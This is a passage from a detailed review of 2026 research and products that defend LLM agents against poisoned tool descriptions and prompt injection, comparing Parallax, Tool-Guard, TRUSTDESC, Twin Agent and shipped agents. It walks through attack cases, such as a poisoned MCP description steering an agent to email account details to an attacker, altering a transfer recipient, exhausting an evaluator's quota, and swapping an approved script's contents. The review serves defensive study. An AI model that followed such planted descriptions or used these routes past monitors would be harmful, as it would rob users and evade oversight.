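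The same page claims that "adding an MCP server does not weaken security". This is reasonable for calls to the new server's tools, but it overlooks how the server's descriptions can affect calls to other tools. Developers can also place Shield between a different agent and its MCP servers. According to OpenParallax's *MCP Proxy*, the client then sees the same tools and schemas as it would without Shield, so it would presumably receive a poisoned description unchanged.

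Local MCP servers pose a second problem, because the engine runs each one as its own child process on the trusted side of the boundary. The sandbox described in the documentation applies to the agent process, not to these servers. If a server's code is malicious as well as its description, the code would presumably run with the user's ordinary rights and never need Shield's approval.

### The account-backup email in Parallax

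If the user in Shi and colleagues' account-backup example ran OpenParallax, and the planner had loaded the group containing the backup tool, the poisoned description would be in the planner's context, as it would be in an ordinary agent. The planner might well then propose emailing the account details to the attacker.

The agent process can't send the email, so it passes the proposed call to the engine. Unless the user has written a rule about email, the call passes the pattern rules, skips the classifier and reaches the evaluator. The call would send account details to an unfamiliar address "for verification". The evaluator might block it because it looks like a common fraud, or refer it to the user, but it can't tell that the user asked only for a transfer.

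The labels might also stop the email. If the account details came from a file with a restricted label, the session's label would count against sending the email. If they came from a bank's server, the outcome would depend on whether a content pattern matched them.

The evaluator is less likely to catch the attack if the description changes an argument instead of adding an action. Suppose the description causes the planner to send the $5,000 to account C instead of account B. The evaluator would see an ordinary transfer. Only the user's request would show that the account is wrong, and Fokou deliberately withholds that request from the evaluator. Attacks that changed an argument were the most successful kind in Wang and colleagues' 2025 MCPTox tests.

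If the email tool comes from an MCP server, the evaluator may not be involved. By default, MCP calls go to Tier 1, and the classifier is an optional download. Without the classifier, Shield allows a call that matches none of the pattern rules, as long as it passes the checks on data labels.

### Testing with a model assumed to be compromised

Fokou first tried his attacks on whole agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. These models refused every attack, with or without Shield, so these tests couldn't show whether Shield made any difference. The small model Qwen 2.5 3B did comply in a brief manual test.

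Fokou therefore removed the model from the test and sent harmful tool calls directly to Shield, a method he calls Assume-Compromise Evaluation. He argues that attackers target the same training that produces the model's refusals, and that safety instructions in a prompt are useless once the model reading them is compromised. Shield is meant for that case. Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 measurements support the assumption that models can be compromised better than Fokou's own trials do, since poisoned tools succeeded in more than 40 per cent of runs against several current models.

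The suite contains 280 harmful calls and 50 legitimate actions, such as installing a software package or sending an ordinary email. The evaluator was Claude Haiku 4.5. Fokou tested the default setting and a strict one, in which the classifier checks every type of action:

| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strict | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

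The evaluator allowed all three calls that got through in the default setting. One deleted a temporary file, one listed the system's environment variables, and one sent data to a web address that looked like a validation service. The last call closely resembles the account-backup example, in which the attacker also presents the theft as verification.

The strict setting would be hard to use. If each legitimate action had an independent 36 per cent chance of rejection, a task with ten actions would finish uninterrupted about 1 per cent of the time.

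Fokou also measured how long Shield took to decide on the harmful calls:

| Deciding tier | Calls | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, policy | 43 | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| 1, rules and classifier | 163 | 1,947 ms | 2,335 ms | 2,638 ms |
| 2, evaluator | 73 | 2,089 ms | 3,379 ms | 4,781 ms |

He attributes most of the Tier 1 delay to how the program loads the classifier and expects to reduce it to less than 50 milliseconds. The evaluator's two-second delay is harder to avoid because it comes from a call to an outside model. Most legitimate actions should finish at Tier 0, but emails and web requests would usually wait for the evaluator.

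### How much the figures support

The zero in the default setting is less reassuring than it looks, because 50 actions is a small sample. If Shield wrongly blocks a share *p* of legitimate actions, the chance that it blocks none of 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

```
(1 − p)^50 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058
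```

So the true rate could be nearly 6 per cent, even if the 50 actions are typical of real use. At that rate, about 45 per cent of ten-action tasks would have at least one false alarm, again assuming false alarms are independent.

In the strict test, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms and the evaluator caused the other four, on commands that follow the same path in both settings. Fokou attributes the difference between the settings to variation in the evaluator's answers and says the four blocks may or may not recur. Another run in the default setting might therefore have had a few false alarms too.

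The figure of 277 is also probably optimistic. Early tests showed that the rules did not cover password files, some system files and the agent's own folder. Fokou added rules for these and 17 new attack patterns, then reported the improved results. He considers such changes a normal part of maintaining a security policy, which is fair, but the final score partly measures how well the rules fit cases he had already seen. New attacks would be a better test. The documentation now lists 79 pattern rules instead of 37, so the published results don't exactly describe the current version.

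The published counts of attacks blocked by each tier (43, 163, 73 and 1) add up to 280, but the default setting blocked only 277. The counts may come from the strict setting, or may include the evaluator's three wrong decisions. Fokou doesn't explain the discrepancy.

He uses the count to argue that the system stays safe on Tiers 0 and 1 alone, for example after the evaluator has used up its daily calls. Those two tiers handled 206 of the 280 attacks. The other 74 needed the evaluator or a person, so a compromised planner might benefit from using up the evaluator's daily calls first.

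More importantly, the test measured the validator, not the process boundary. Fokou sent the calls straight to Shield, which would presumably have produced the same results if it had shared a process with the model. The test also did not measure how often a poisoned description leads to a harmful call, or how many of the user's tasks the whole agent completes. The suite includes a category for indirect injection, but Shield received only the resulting calls, not the hostile text.

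Fokou nearly concedes this point when he compares Parallax with SEAgent, which checks an agent's actions inside a single process. He accepts that SEAgent's arrangement is sufficient against attackers who act only through the model's proposed actions. Parallax adds protection against attackers who target the validator itself. A poisoned description normally works through the model's proposals, so by Fokou's account a separate process adds least against this kind of attack.

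Most of the limitations Fokou states concern Shield and the engine. The classifier learned to recognise hostile text rather than harmful actions, and the labels miss sensitive data that no rule describes. Human approval is slow. If an attacker compromises the engine, the whole design fails. Fokou worked alone and published the paper as a preprint, and the results need independent replication.

### Splitting the reader from the sender

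In a second experiment, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested the separation itself by dividing an email assistant into two agents. They used OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent platform. Their paper, *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, appeared in March, a month before Parallax.

The first agent, the reader, reads incoming emails and can only store a summary. The second, the actor, can send email but sees only the reader's summary. In the full version, the summary is a JSON message with named fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. The arrangement resembles Willison's Dual LLM pattern, except that the actor reads text the reader wrote.

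The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge and tried them on a single agent running GPT-5-mini. Only 649, or 2.83 per cent, still worked. They then tested the defences on those 649:

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
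|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with JSON messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents without JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with JSON | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate against the single agent is 100 per cent because the 649 attacks were chosen for having succeeded against it. Some may have succeeded partly by luck and would have failed against the same agent on a second attempt, so the defences may appear to have stopped more attacks than they did. The difference between 92 successes and 2 is too large to explain this way, so dividing the tools and the reading between two agents clearly did more than changing the message format. The drop from 2 to 0 is too small to show that JSON adds anything once the agents are separate.

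Hostile content still reached the actor. In the full version, 63.7 per cent of the injections left traces in the reader's summaries. A simple filter checked the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but Cheng and Tsao set it only to record matches, so every summary went through. The actor did not act on the traces, perhaps because summarising had removed the persuasive wording.

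That might not hold against an attacker who knows the design. The challenge participants wrote their attacks for a single agent and had no reason to make them survive a summary and then influence a second model. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks adapted to their defence and acknowledge that such attacks might get through. They also report no utility figures, so it isn't clear how well the actor could answer ordinary emails from a summary.

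The two agents probably did not run as separate processes, though Cheng and Tsao don't say. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing*, several agents run side by side in one gateway, each with its own workspace and history, though users can add a container for each agent. OpenClawBot's *Multi-Agent Routing*, a copy of the same documentation, specifies "one gateway process". The result is therefore best read as evidence for separating contexts and dividing tools, which worked well here with no sign of a process boundary between the agents.

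The study also did not test poisoned tool descriptions. The hostile text was in emails, and the actor's few tools were the researchers' own. A poisoned description would reach the actor directly, as it would reach the privileged model in Willison's pattern.

### What a sandbox around the tools adds

Neither study measures security and everyday usefulness together in much detail. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) adds protections step by step and reports the drawbacks of each. In this design, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it, a privileged executor runs it and an auditor reviews the records. The benchmark has 313 cases, mostly commands to a Windows computer. Jing assumes the attacker already controls the agent.

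The attack figures below come from 117 commands written to evade the rules, for example by spelling a forbidden file path in an unusual way. The other column shows how many of 54 ordinary operations each version denied:

| Protection | Attack success rate | Ordinary operations denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
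| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the whole fall from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent. It checks the file that a command actually reaches, so unusual spellings matter less. It also caused all six denials of ordinary operations, which Jing attributes to the gate allowing work in the temporary folder when the sandbox did not. Better configuration could presumably prevent some of these denials.

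For comparison, Jing told three language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and gave them 59 of the evasive commands. The commands succeeded in 89.8 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 5, 94.9 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. These rates look worse than they are because Jing counts a request for confirmation as if the action had gone ahead, on the grounds that an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. A model that correctly stopped to ask the user would still have failed. Jing applies the same rule to the gate, but the comparison is of little use for judging an agent whose user does answer.

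The 7.7 per cent is a prediction from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the model had predicted five other commands. One of the commands that had an effect deleted a file on a different drive, outside the permitted area. A direct comparison of 88 pairs of runs, with and without the sandbox, is more convincing. Removing the sandbox allowed 45 more commands to run, and no command ran only with it on.

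The tests also exposed a weakness that may affect Parallax. Jing's first version checked that the approved request had not changed but did not check the file it referred to. An attacker could get a harmless script approved, replace its contents and then run it. In two of seven such tests, the agent deleted a decoy file. When the executor also checked the file's exact contents, the design blocked 90.3 per cent of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3 per cent. OpenParallax compares a digest of the tool's name and arguments before running an action. If the argument is only the name of a script, changing the script's contents would not change the digest.

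None of Jing's comparisons isolates the effect of running the planner in its own process. The measured gain came from restricting the programs that carry out the planner's requests. Those restrictions suit commands whose harm depends on which file they touch. Jing excludes supply-chain attacks, which would include attacks by a dishonest tool provider.

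## 2026: limiting which descriptions the planner sees together

Parallax and Jing's design both let a poisoned description reach the planner and try to stop the resulting actions. Tool-Guard, which Shi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, was designed specifically to defend against cross-tool poisoning. It also checks each action before it runs, but if an action fails the check, the planner tries again without seeing the rejected tool's description next to all the others.

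### The attack on five existing defences

They first tested whether defences against ordinary prompt injection would also stop cross-tool poisoning. GPT-4o worked through AgentDojo's 97 tasks while the attacker pursued one goal in each setting: sending money to the attacker in banking, posting messages to a leak channel in Slack, reserving a hotel for the attacker in travel, and forwarding emails in office work. They poisoned the tools the agent used least: 5 of 11 in banking, 5 of 11 in Slack, 12 of 24 in travel and 12 of 27 in office work. They describe this as about 40 per cent of the tools, but the counts come to about 47 per cent. The added text instructed the planner to call a sensitive tool, such as the one for sending money, before using the poisoned one.

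Three of the defences are simple. One adds a warning to the system prompt, another repeats the user's request after every tool result, and the third, a tool filter, removes tools that don't seem to fit the task. Drift and Progent are more elaborate and generate security rules for the task, which they use to restrict tool calls. For these two, Shi and colleagues added text meant to mislead the component that generates the rules.

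| Defence | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Utility without attack, undefended | Utility without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in system prompt | 42.27% | 19.59% | 80.41% | 76.29% |
| Tool filter | 42.27% | 10.31% | 78.35% | 69.07% |
| Repeated request | 39.18% | 43.30% | 76.29% | 85.57% |
| Drift | 20.62% | 24.74% | 76.29% | 68.04% |
| Progent | 31.96% | 19.59% | 73.20% | 43.30% |

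The undefended rates differ because the comparisons used separate runs and, for Drift and Progent, different attack texts. In the travel tasks, the undefended agent followed none of the attacks in Drift's comparison and all of them in Progent's. The rows therefore show roughly how much each defence helped, but they aren't a reliable way to rank them.

Repeating the user's request probably failed because the poisoned description also stays in the planner's context at every step. The tool filter did best, but it also removed useful tools, and utility on the office tasks fell from 77.5 to 57.5 per cent. Progent's rules blocked so much that the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

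Shi and colleagues conclude that cross-tool poisoning does little damage to utility, but the damage depends on the model and the setting. In the run they later used as a baseline for Tool-Guard, GPT-4o's utility fell from 76.29 to 54.64 per cent under attack, and in the travel tasks it fell from 65 to 20 per cent. A user of that travel agent would probably notice that something was wrong, even without noticing the theft.

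### Two lists and two planning calls

Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools. The "influenced" list starts empty, and the "others" list starts with every tool. In plain notation, the procedure is:

```
influenced = no tools
others     = all tools

repeat:
    A = planner(memory, descriptions of influenced tools)
    B = planner(memory, descriptions of other tools)

    if only one of A and B is a tool call:  action = that one
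    if both are tool calls:                 action = either
    if neither is a tool call:              stop

    if action is aligned and not suspicious:
        run it and update memory
    else:
        put its tool in influenced, remove it from others
```

Each planning call can also report that no tool on its list is suitable, and one of the two usually does. If both return a tool, Tool-Guard chooses between them by a fixed rule or at random, since either may be a reasonable next step.

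Two further model calls check the chosen action. The alignment check receives the user's request and the steps approved so far, and tests whether the tool could help with the task, directly or by gathering information. The suspicion check also receives the results of earlier tool calls. It tests whether the arguments come from the request or those results, or follow from them by a simple calculation.

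If either check fails, the tool moves to the influenced list and the planner tries again. Tool-Guard allows three attempts at the same call. Optionally, a tool returns to the other list after several of its later calls pass.

A tool on the influenced list may be malicious, but it is more likely to be a legitimate tool that another tool's description has caused the planner to misuse. Tool-Guard separates the listed tool from the rest, so it doesn't need to identify which description contains the attacker's text.

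The checks also have information that Parallax's evaluator lacks. If a poisoned description changed the destination of the $5,000 from account B to account C, the suspicion check could compare the account with the user's request. Shi and colleagues tested added actions but not altered arguments, so it is unclear how often the check would catch such a change.

The additional information also creates a risk, because the suspicion check accepts any recipient that appears in an earlier tool result. An attacker who controlled both a description and the text some tool returned could make an address look legitimate by putting it in that text. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who changes only descriptions.

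### The bank transfer in two rounds

In the account-backup example, Tool-Guard should stop the theft in the first round and resume the user's task in the second:

1. **First round.** The influenced list is empty, so the first planning call finds no suitable tool. The second call reads all four descriptions, including the false notice, and proposes emailing the account details to the outside address. The alignment check might accept this, because an email could conceivably prepare for a transfer. The suspicion check should reject it, because the address is in neither the user's request nor any tool result. Tool-Guard moves the email tool to the influenced list, and no email leaves.
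2. **Second round.** The first planning call reads the user's request and the email tool's description. Nothing there calls for an email, so it finds no suitable tool. The second call reads the descriptions for verification, transfers and backups. The false notice is still among them, but this call can't propose an email, so it proposes verifying the user's identity. Both checks accept this and the step runs.

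The lists stay as they are for the next step, when the second planning call can propose the transfer.

The email tool remains available throughout. If the user had also asked the agent to email a confirmation to their accountant, the first planning call could have proposed that email without reading the false notice.

But the split does nothing to prevent the first bad proposal, because in the first round the planner reads all the descriptions together, as it would in an ordinary agent. If the suspicion check had accepted the email, Tool-Guard would have sent it without a second round.

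Having only two lists is another limitation. If a poisoned tool itself fails a check, it joins the tools already on the influenced list, where its description can affect them again. The checks would then have to catch the next harmful proposal too.

### Extending the lists to MCP servers

Shi and colleagues propose sorting whole Model Context Protocol servers into the two lists. If the planner proposed a suspicious email, the email server and all its tools would move to the influenced list. A weather server left on the other list could no longer affect how the planner used the email tools.

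Grouping by server makes sense because one provider usually writes all of a server's descriptions, but it doesn't protect a sensitive tool from a poisoned description on the same server. All the servers also start on one list, so the first proposal again depends on the checks. Shi and colleagues describe this extension but report no experiments with it.

Both versions are forms of context separation, and neither requires separate operating-system processes.

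### Results by model

Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo with five models:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Utility without attack, undefended | Utility without attack, defended | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.31% | 1.03% | 64.95% | 68.04% | 59.79% | 58.76% |
| GPT-4o | 43.30% | 2.06% | 76.29% | 72.16% | 54.64% | 58.76% |
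| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.96% | 1.03% | 69.07% | 78.35% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.58% | 0% | 60.82% | 62.89% | 27.84% | 37.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.12% | 1.03% | 69.07% | 69.07% | 72.16% | 67.01% |

With 97 tasks, 2.06 per cent is two successful attacks. With GPT-4o, successes fell from 42 to two, a drop far too large to be chance. The effect with Claude 3.5 Haiku is much less certain, because only four attacks worked without the defence.

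Stopping an attack did not always allow the agent to complete the user's task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.2 per cent of the Slack attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none succeeded with Tool-Guard. However, the agent completed none of the user's Slack tasks under attack in either case, so an attacker could still have disrupted its work.

The table comes from single runs, but Shi and colleagues also ran Tool-Guard five times with three of the models. The attack success rate averaged 0.82 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 1.54 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.40 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's utility without an attack averaged 69.08 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.33 percentage points. The table's figure of 72.16 per cent is slightly above this average, and small differences in utility between rows mean little. Shi and colleagues give no five-run averages for the undefended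 agents.

On Agent Security Bench, which has more than 400 tools, they likewise report negligible attack success with five OpenAI models.

All the models are older than the 2026 paper. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and the two Gemini models from 2025. Without a defence, the attack's success rate ranged from about 4 to 53 per cent across the five models tested on AgentDojo, so Tool-Guard's benefit with a newer model would probably depend on how well that model resists the attack by itself. A better model might also perform Tool-Guard's checks better, but nobody has measured this.

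### Attacks designed to get past the checks

An attacker who knows about Tool-Guard can write a description designed to get past its checks. Shi and colleagues tested three such variants with GPT-4o-mini, adding false assurances that the harmful step suited the user's task, that the attacker's account number was legitimate, or both. None succeeded against Tool-Guard, because in these attacks the checks never received the poisoned description and so the assurances couldn't affect them. Against the undefended agent, the variants worked slightly less often than the original text, perhaps because the extra wording diluted the instruction.

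They also used PAIR and TAP, two automated methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an attack in response to the results:

| Attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10.31% | 0% |
| PAIR | 15.45% | 2.06% |
| TAP | 13.40% | 0% |

PAIR's two successes suggest that the checks can fail against adaptive attacks, though the numbers are too small to estimate how often. GPT-4o-mini was also easy to defend, because it followed only about one attack in ten even with no defence. Running these tests on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been more informative.

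Shi and colleagues argue that an instruction blunt enough to influence the planner leads to an action that the checks easily reject. This is plausible when the attacker wants money sent to an unfamiliar account, but less convincing when the harmful action resembles the user's task. Tool-Guard failed on a request to summarise an article and send it to a colleague, and on two requests concerning shared or large files. Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the checks failing to distinguish the user's tasks from the attacker's goals.

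In another test, they poisoned four of the most used tools and added a malicious tool that closely resembled the one for sending money. This raised the undefended rate from 10.31 to 19.59 per cent, while the defended rate stayed in the low single digits.

### Time and tokens

Tool-Guard makes up to four model calls per step, two for planning and two for checking. With GPT-4o-mini, it took about 3.7 times as long as the undefended agent. A banking task took 14.8 seconds instead of 4.0, and a travel task took 40.5 instead of 11.7. Progent took 1.2 times as long as the undefended agent, and Drift took 7.3 times as long.

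The number of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, rose much less. Without attacks, Tool-Guard used 1.22 million tokens to complete the benchmark, about 1.45 times the undefended agent's 0.84 million. Progent used 3.07 million and Drift 3.45 million. The two lists share no tools, so Tool-Guard doesn't have to send every description twice.

Tripling the number of tools increased the time for an ordinary Slack task from 25.0 to 30.6 seconds. The method may therefore work with a fairly large collection of tools, provided the descriptions still fit in the model's context.

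### What the checks and the split contributed

Shi and colleagues also tested reduced versions of Tool-Guard with GPT-4o. One kept the checks but did not divide the tools. Another hid a rejected tool from the planner instead of giving it a separate planning call.

| Version | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 2.06% | 55.67% | 26.80% |
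| Checks, with rejected tools hidden | 3.09% | 62.89% | 41.23% |
| Full Tool-Guard | 2.06% | 72.16% | 58.76% |

The checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, so they account for the measured security. Splitting the tools raised utility from 55.67 to 72.16 per cent when there was no attack, and more than doubled it under attack.

This result is somewhat surprising because the full title of *Think Twice Before You Act* attributes the protection to "isolated planning", which mainly helped the agent recover after a rejected call. Checks alone would still be a poor choice for most users, because an agent that completes only about a quarter of its tasks under attack is hardly usable.

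The experiment doesn't show how much security separating the descriptions could provide without the checks. Tool-Guard moves a tool only after a check fails, so Shi and colleagues had no version that used separation alone. A harness could instead keep each provider's descriptions apart from the start, but they didn't test this.

It is also unclear how completely the experiments separated the descriptions. The published algorithm makes two planning calls, but the planning prompt in the appendix contains both lists and requires the model to choose a tool from one of them. With that prompt, the planner would still read the false notice while considering the email tool. Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference. If they used the printed prompt, the gain in utility came from labelling the tools, not from hiding some descriptions from each planning call.

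### How demanding the security test was

Because the checks supplied the security, the value of the test depends on how hard the attacks were to recognise. Some were rather obvious. The attacker's account number in the published example begins with "EVIL", and one of the attack goals was to post messages to a channel named for leaked data. The suspicion check's instructions list accounts and addresses with "attacker-like patterns" as suspicious.

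A real attacker would use an ordinary account number. The check might still detect that the number was missing from the user's request, but its instructions tell it to accept an action unless the arguments contain clear attacker patterns. The alignment check likewise accepts a tool unless it is completely unrelated to the task. Shi and colleagues reversed these defaults in another test with GPT-4o-mini, and attack success stayed near zero. The result therefore didn't depend on the defaults, but the test doesn't show how the checks would handle a less conspicuous account number.

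The checks are also less isolated from tool descriptions than Shi and colleagues suggest. The paper states that poisoned descriptions never enter the checks' context, but the alignment check's prompt includes the description of the tool being checked. In the account-backup example, this is the email tool, whose description is not poisoned, so the false notice stays out of the prompt. If an attacker had poisoned that description, the prompt would contain the attacker's text.

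### Replacing the description with one based on code

Tool-Guard keeps the provider's text and limits what it can affect. TRUSTDESC, a system from Pennsylvania State University, replaces that text with a new description generated from the tool's source code. It does this whether or not the original looks suspicious, so unlike a scanner, it does not have to recognise hostile text. In the running example, the backup tool's code only backs up account information, so its new description should not mention sending an email.

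*TRUSTDESC* describes three stages:

1. **Finding the relevant code.** One server may contain many tools that share functions. The system traces the functions a tool can call, and a language model removes code that can't run when the agent uses that tool. One charting tool had code for custom styles, but no part of the program ever supplied a style. Without this stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly described custom styles as available.
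2. **Writing the description.** The attacker may have put misleading text in the code too. The system therefore deletes comments, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and has a language model remove promotional words from the names. Another model call then summarises the remaining code.
3. **Testing the description.** A language model turns the claims into small tasks, an agent attempts them, and a model judges the results. One draft claimed that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so the system corrected the description.

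The researchers tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1 per cent of the tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7 per cent with the new ones. Half the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have favoured them slightly. Many of the originals were also poor, and seven didn't explain their arguments at all. With Gemini 3 Flash, generating a description cost $0.013 and took about 26 seconds.

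They also collected seven published examples of poisoned tools. Five contained hostile instructions, and the other two only exaggerated the tool's merits to make the planner choose it. None of these instructions or claims appeared in the new descriptions. The researchers only compared the texts and did not run an agent, and seven examples are too few for a reliable success rate.

Exaggerated descriptions are a good case for this approach because they contain no instructions for a scanner to find. In a further test, an automated attacker spent 15 rounds changing names in the code to make its version of a tool more attractive than an equally good original. Across the rounds, the agent chose the attacker's version 44.7 to 67.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The rate did not rise steadily. An attacker needs only the version from the best round, but the researchers didn't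 check whether its 67.4 per cent rate would recur.

TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it can't be used on remote servers whose code outsiders can't inspect. The researchers removed eight of their 20 sampled servers because those eight were remote or required paid accounts. They also assume that the code isn't malicious and leave that problem to malware scanners. An accurate description would not make the backup tool safe to run if its program secretly copied the account details elsewhere.

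Some legitimate information isn't in the code either. The transfer tool's description requires identity verification before a transfer. If the transfer code doesn't enforce that rule, TRUSTDESC would have no evidence for it and would presumably leave it out. The planner might then skip a step the bank wanted. Someone would have to add such rules from a source the harness's developer trusts.

### Short hints between two agents

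*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) also restricts what the model with tool access can read. It divides the work between an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted material but can't take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent, which takes those actions without reading the material. Before each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task.

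The idea comes from video compression, which can save space by storing only how a frame differs from what is already stored. The Explore Agent sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it needs to supply only the missing fact needed for the next step. For a bug report, this might be the error message. If the Safe Agent already has enough information, the Explore Agent sends nothing.

The hint is free text, unlike the numbers and fixed choices that Jacob and colleagues allowed in their earlier design. Its safety depends on the assumption that short injections rarely overcome a strong model. A separate model call also examines each hint and blocks suspicious ones. Hu and colleagues offer experimental evidence but no formal guarantee.

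| Test | Model | Arrangement | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
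| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The bug-fixing result is particularly good because the earlier design with restricted types lost about a third of its successes on similar work. Twin Agent did, however, cost about twice as much as the undefended agent on these tasks. On AgentDojo, utility fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent in the Slack tasks but rose in the other three settings, a difference not visible in the average. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL fewer retries to save computation, which lowered its utility somewhat.

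Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the design. They used PAIR to write short harmful hints, then put instructions in the bug report to make the Explore Agent copy a hint verbatim. In a separate test, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. When they ran the complete system on 232 bugs, hints got past the detector in 57 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 (4.7 per cent of the 232). They reran each of those 11 cases five times, and the attack never succeeded again. The attack therefore seems to work only occasionally, but an attacker who can submit many bug reports may need only one success.

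Twin Agent treats tool descriptions as trusted. Its formal model places trusted tool schemas with the system prompt and the user's task, and its experiments on AgentDojo treat only the tools' outputs as untrusted. In the account-backup example, the Safe Agent would read the poisoned description directly. The limit on hints wouldn't apply to the description, and the detector wouldn't examine it.

Moving third-party descriptions to the Explore Agent's side might help, but the Safe Agent would still need to know each tool's name and arguments to call it. A short hint could also contain the harmful part of the false notice, since an instruction to email the account details to a particular address easily fits in 100 characters. Hu and colleagues' detector might block such a hint, but they didn't test it on claims from tool descriptions.

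## What shipped products separate, as of December 2026

ACE, Tool-Guard and Twin Agent are research systems, and OpenParallax is one developer's open-source project. People are more likely to use an agent from a large company, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software, or the agent in Google's Chrome browser. A fair test of whether such a product has adopted privilege separation against tool poisoning has three conditions:

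1. The component that handles the model's input and output runs in a process that can't run tools.
2. Tool descriptions from untrusted providers don't reach the planner that can request privileged actions.
3. Both of these hold by default, in a product that people use.

The process condition applies to the harness, not the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and can't open a file on the user's laptop, but that doesn't protect the user if the harness on the laptop carries out whatever the model requests. The condition about defaults matters because someone who has never heard of tool poisoning has no reason to look for a setting that prevents it.

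A product can fail this test and still resist most attacks, as Claude Fable 5 did in Shaikh and Montaruli's measurements.

### Seven products

An August 2026 SC Media article on defending agents against prompt injection describes the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as promising but "not adopted by any mainstream agent harness", and names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and an agent called Hermes. The author works for Sophos, which sells security products, and recommends measures that companies can take without waiting for the harness makers, so the claim is worth comparing with what those makers have published.

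| Product | What is separated | On by default | Who reads tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands can run in a sandbox; file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it | No | The main model: tool names and server instructions at the start, full descriptions on demand |
| Codex | Shell commands run in a sandbox without network access | Yes | Presumably the main model |
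| Cursor | No separate planner reported | – | The main model, in Invariant Labs' 2025 tests |
| GitHub Copilot | No separate planner reported | – | Presumably the main model; the command-line version can load definitions on demand |
| Gemini CLI | No separate planner reported | – | Unclear |
| OpenClaw | Tool calls can run in a container for each session | No | Presumably the agent's own model |
| Chrome's agent | A second model, which doesn't see web pages, reviews each action | Yes | Unclear |

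We found no evidence, as of December 2026, that any of these seven products meets all three conditions. Our information is better for Claude Code, Codex and Chrome, where it comes from the makers' own accounts, dated between December 2025 and November 2026. For Cursor and Gemini CLI, and for the way Copilot divides its processes, it comes from SC Media and earlier tests, so we could have missed a recent change.

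SC Media's claim is correct for Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 still describes one main model that reads the tool descriptions and requests the actions. The article leaves out Chrome, whose designers borrowed from both research designs but arranged the parts differently.

### Sandboxes around shell commands

The most common protection in these products is a sandbox around the commands the agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic leaves it off by default. If a user turns it on but the computer can't support it, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a second setting.

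The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. Local MCP servers have the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a stronger default. It automatically confines the commands it starts and any programs those commands start, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. These commands have no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud version, the user's stored secrets are available during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent begins work.

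These restrictions could help a lot if a poisoned description led the agent to run a harmful shell command. They do not apply to the account-backup example, where the planner could call an email tool on an MCP server.

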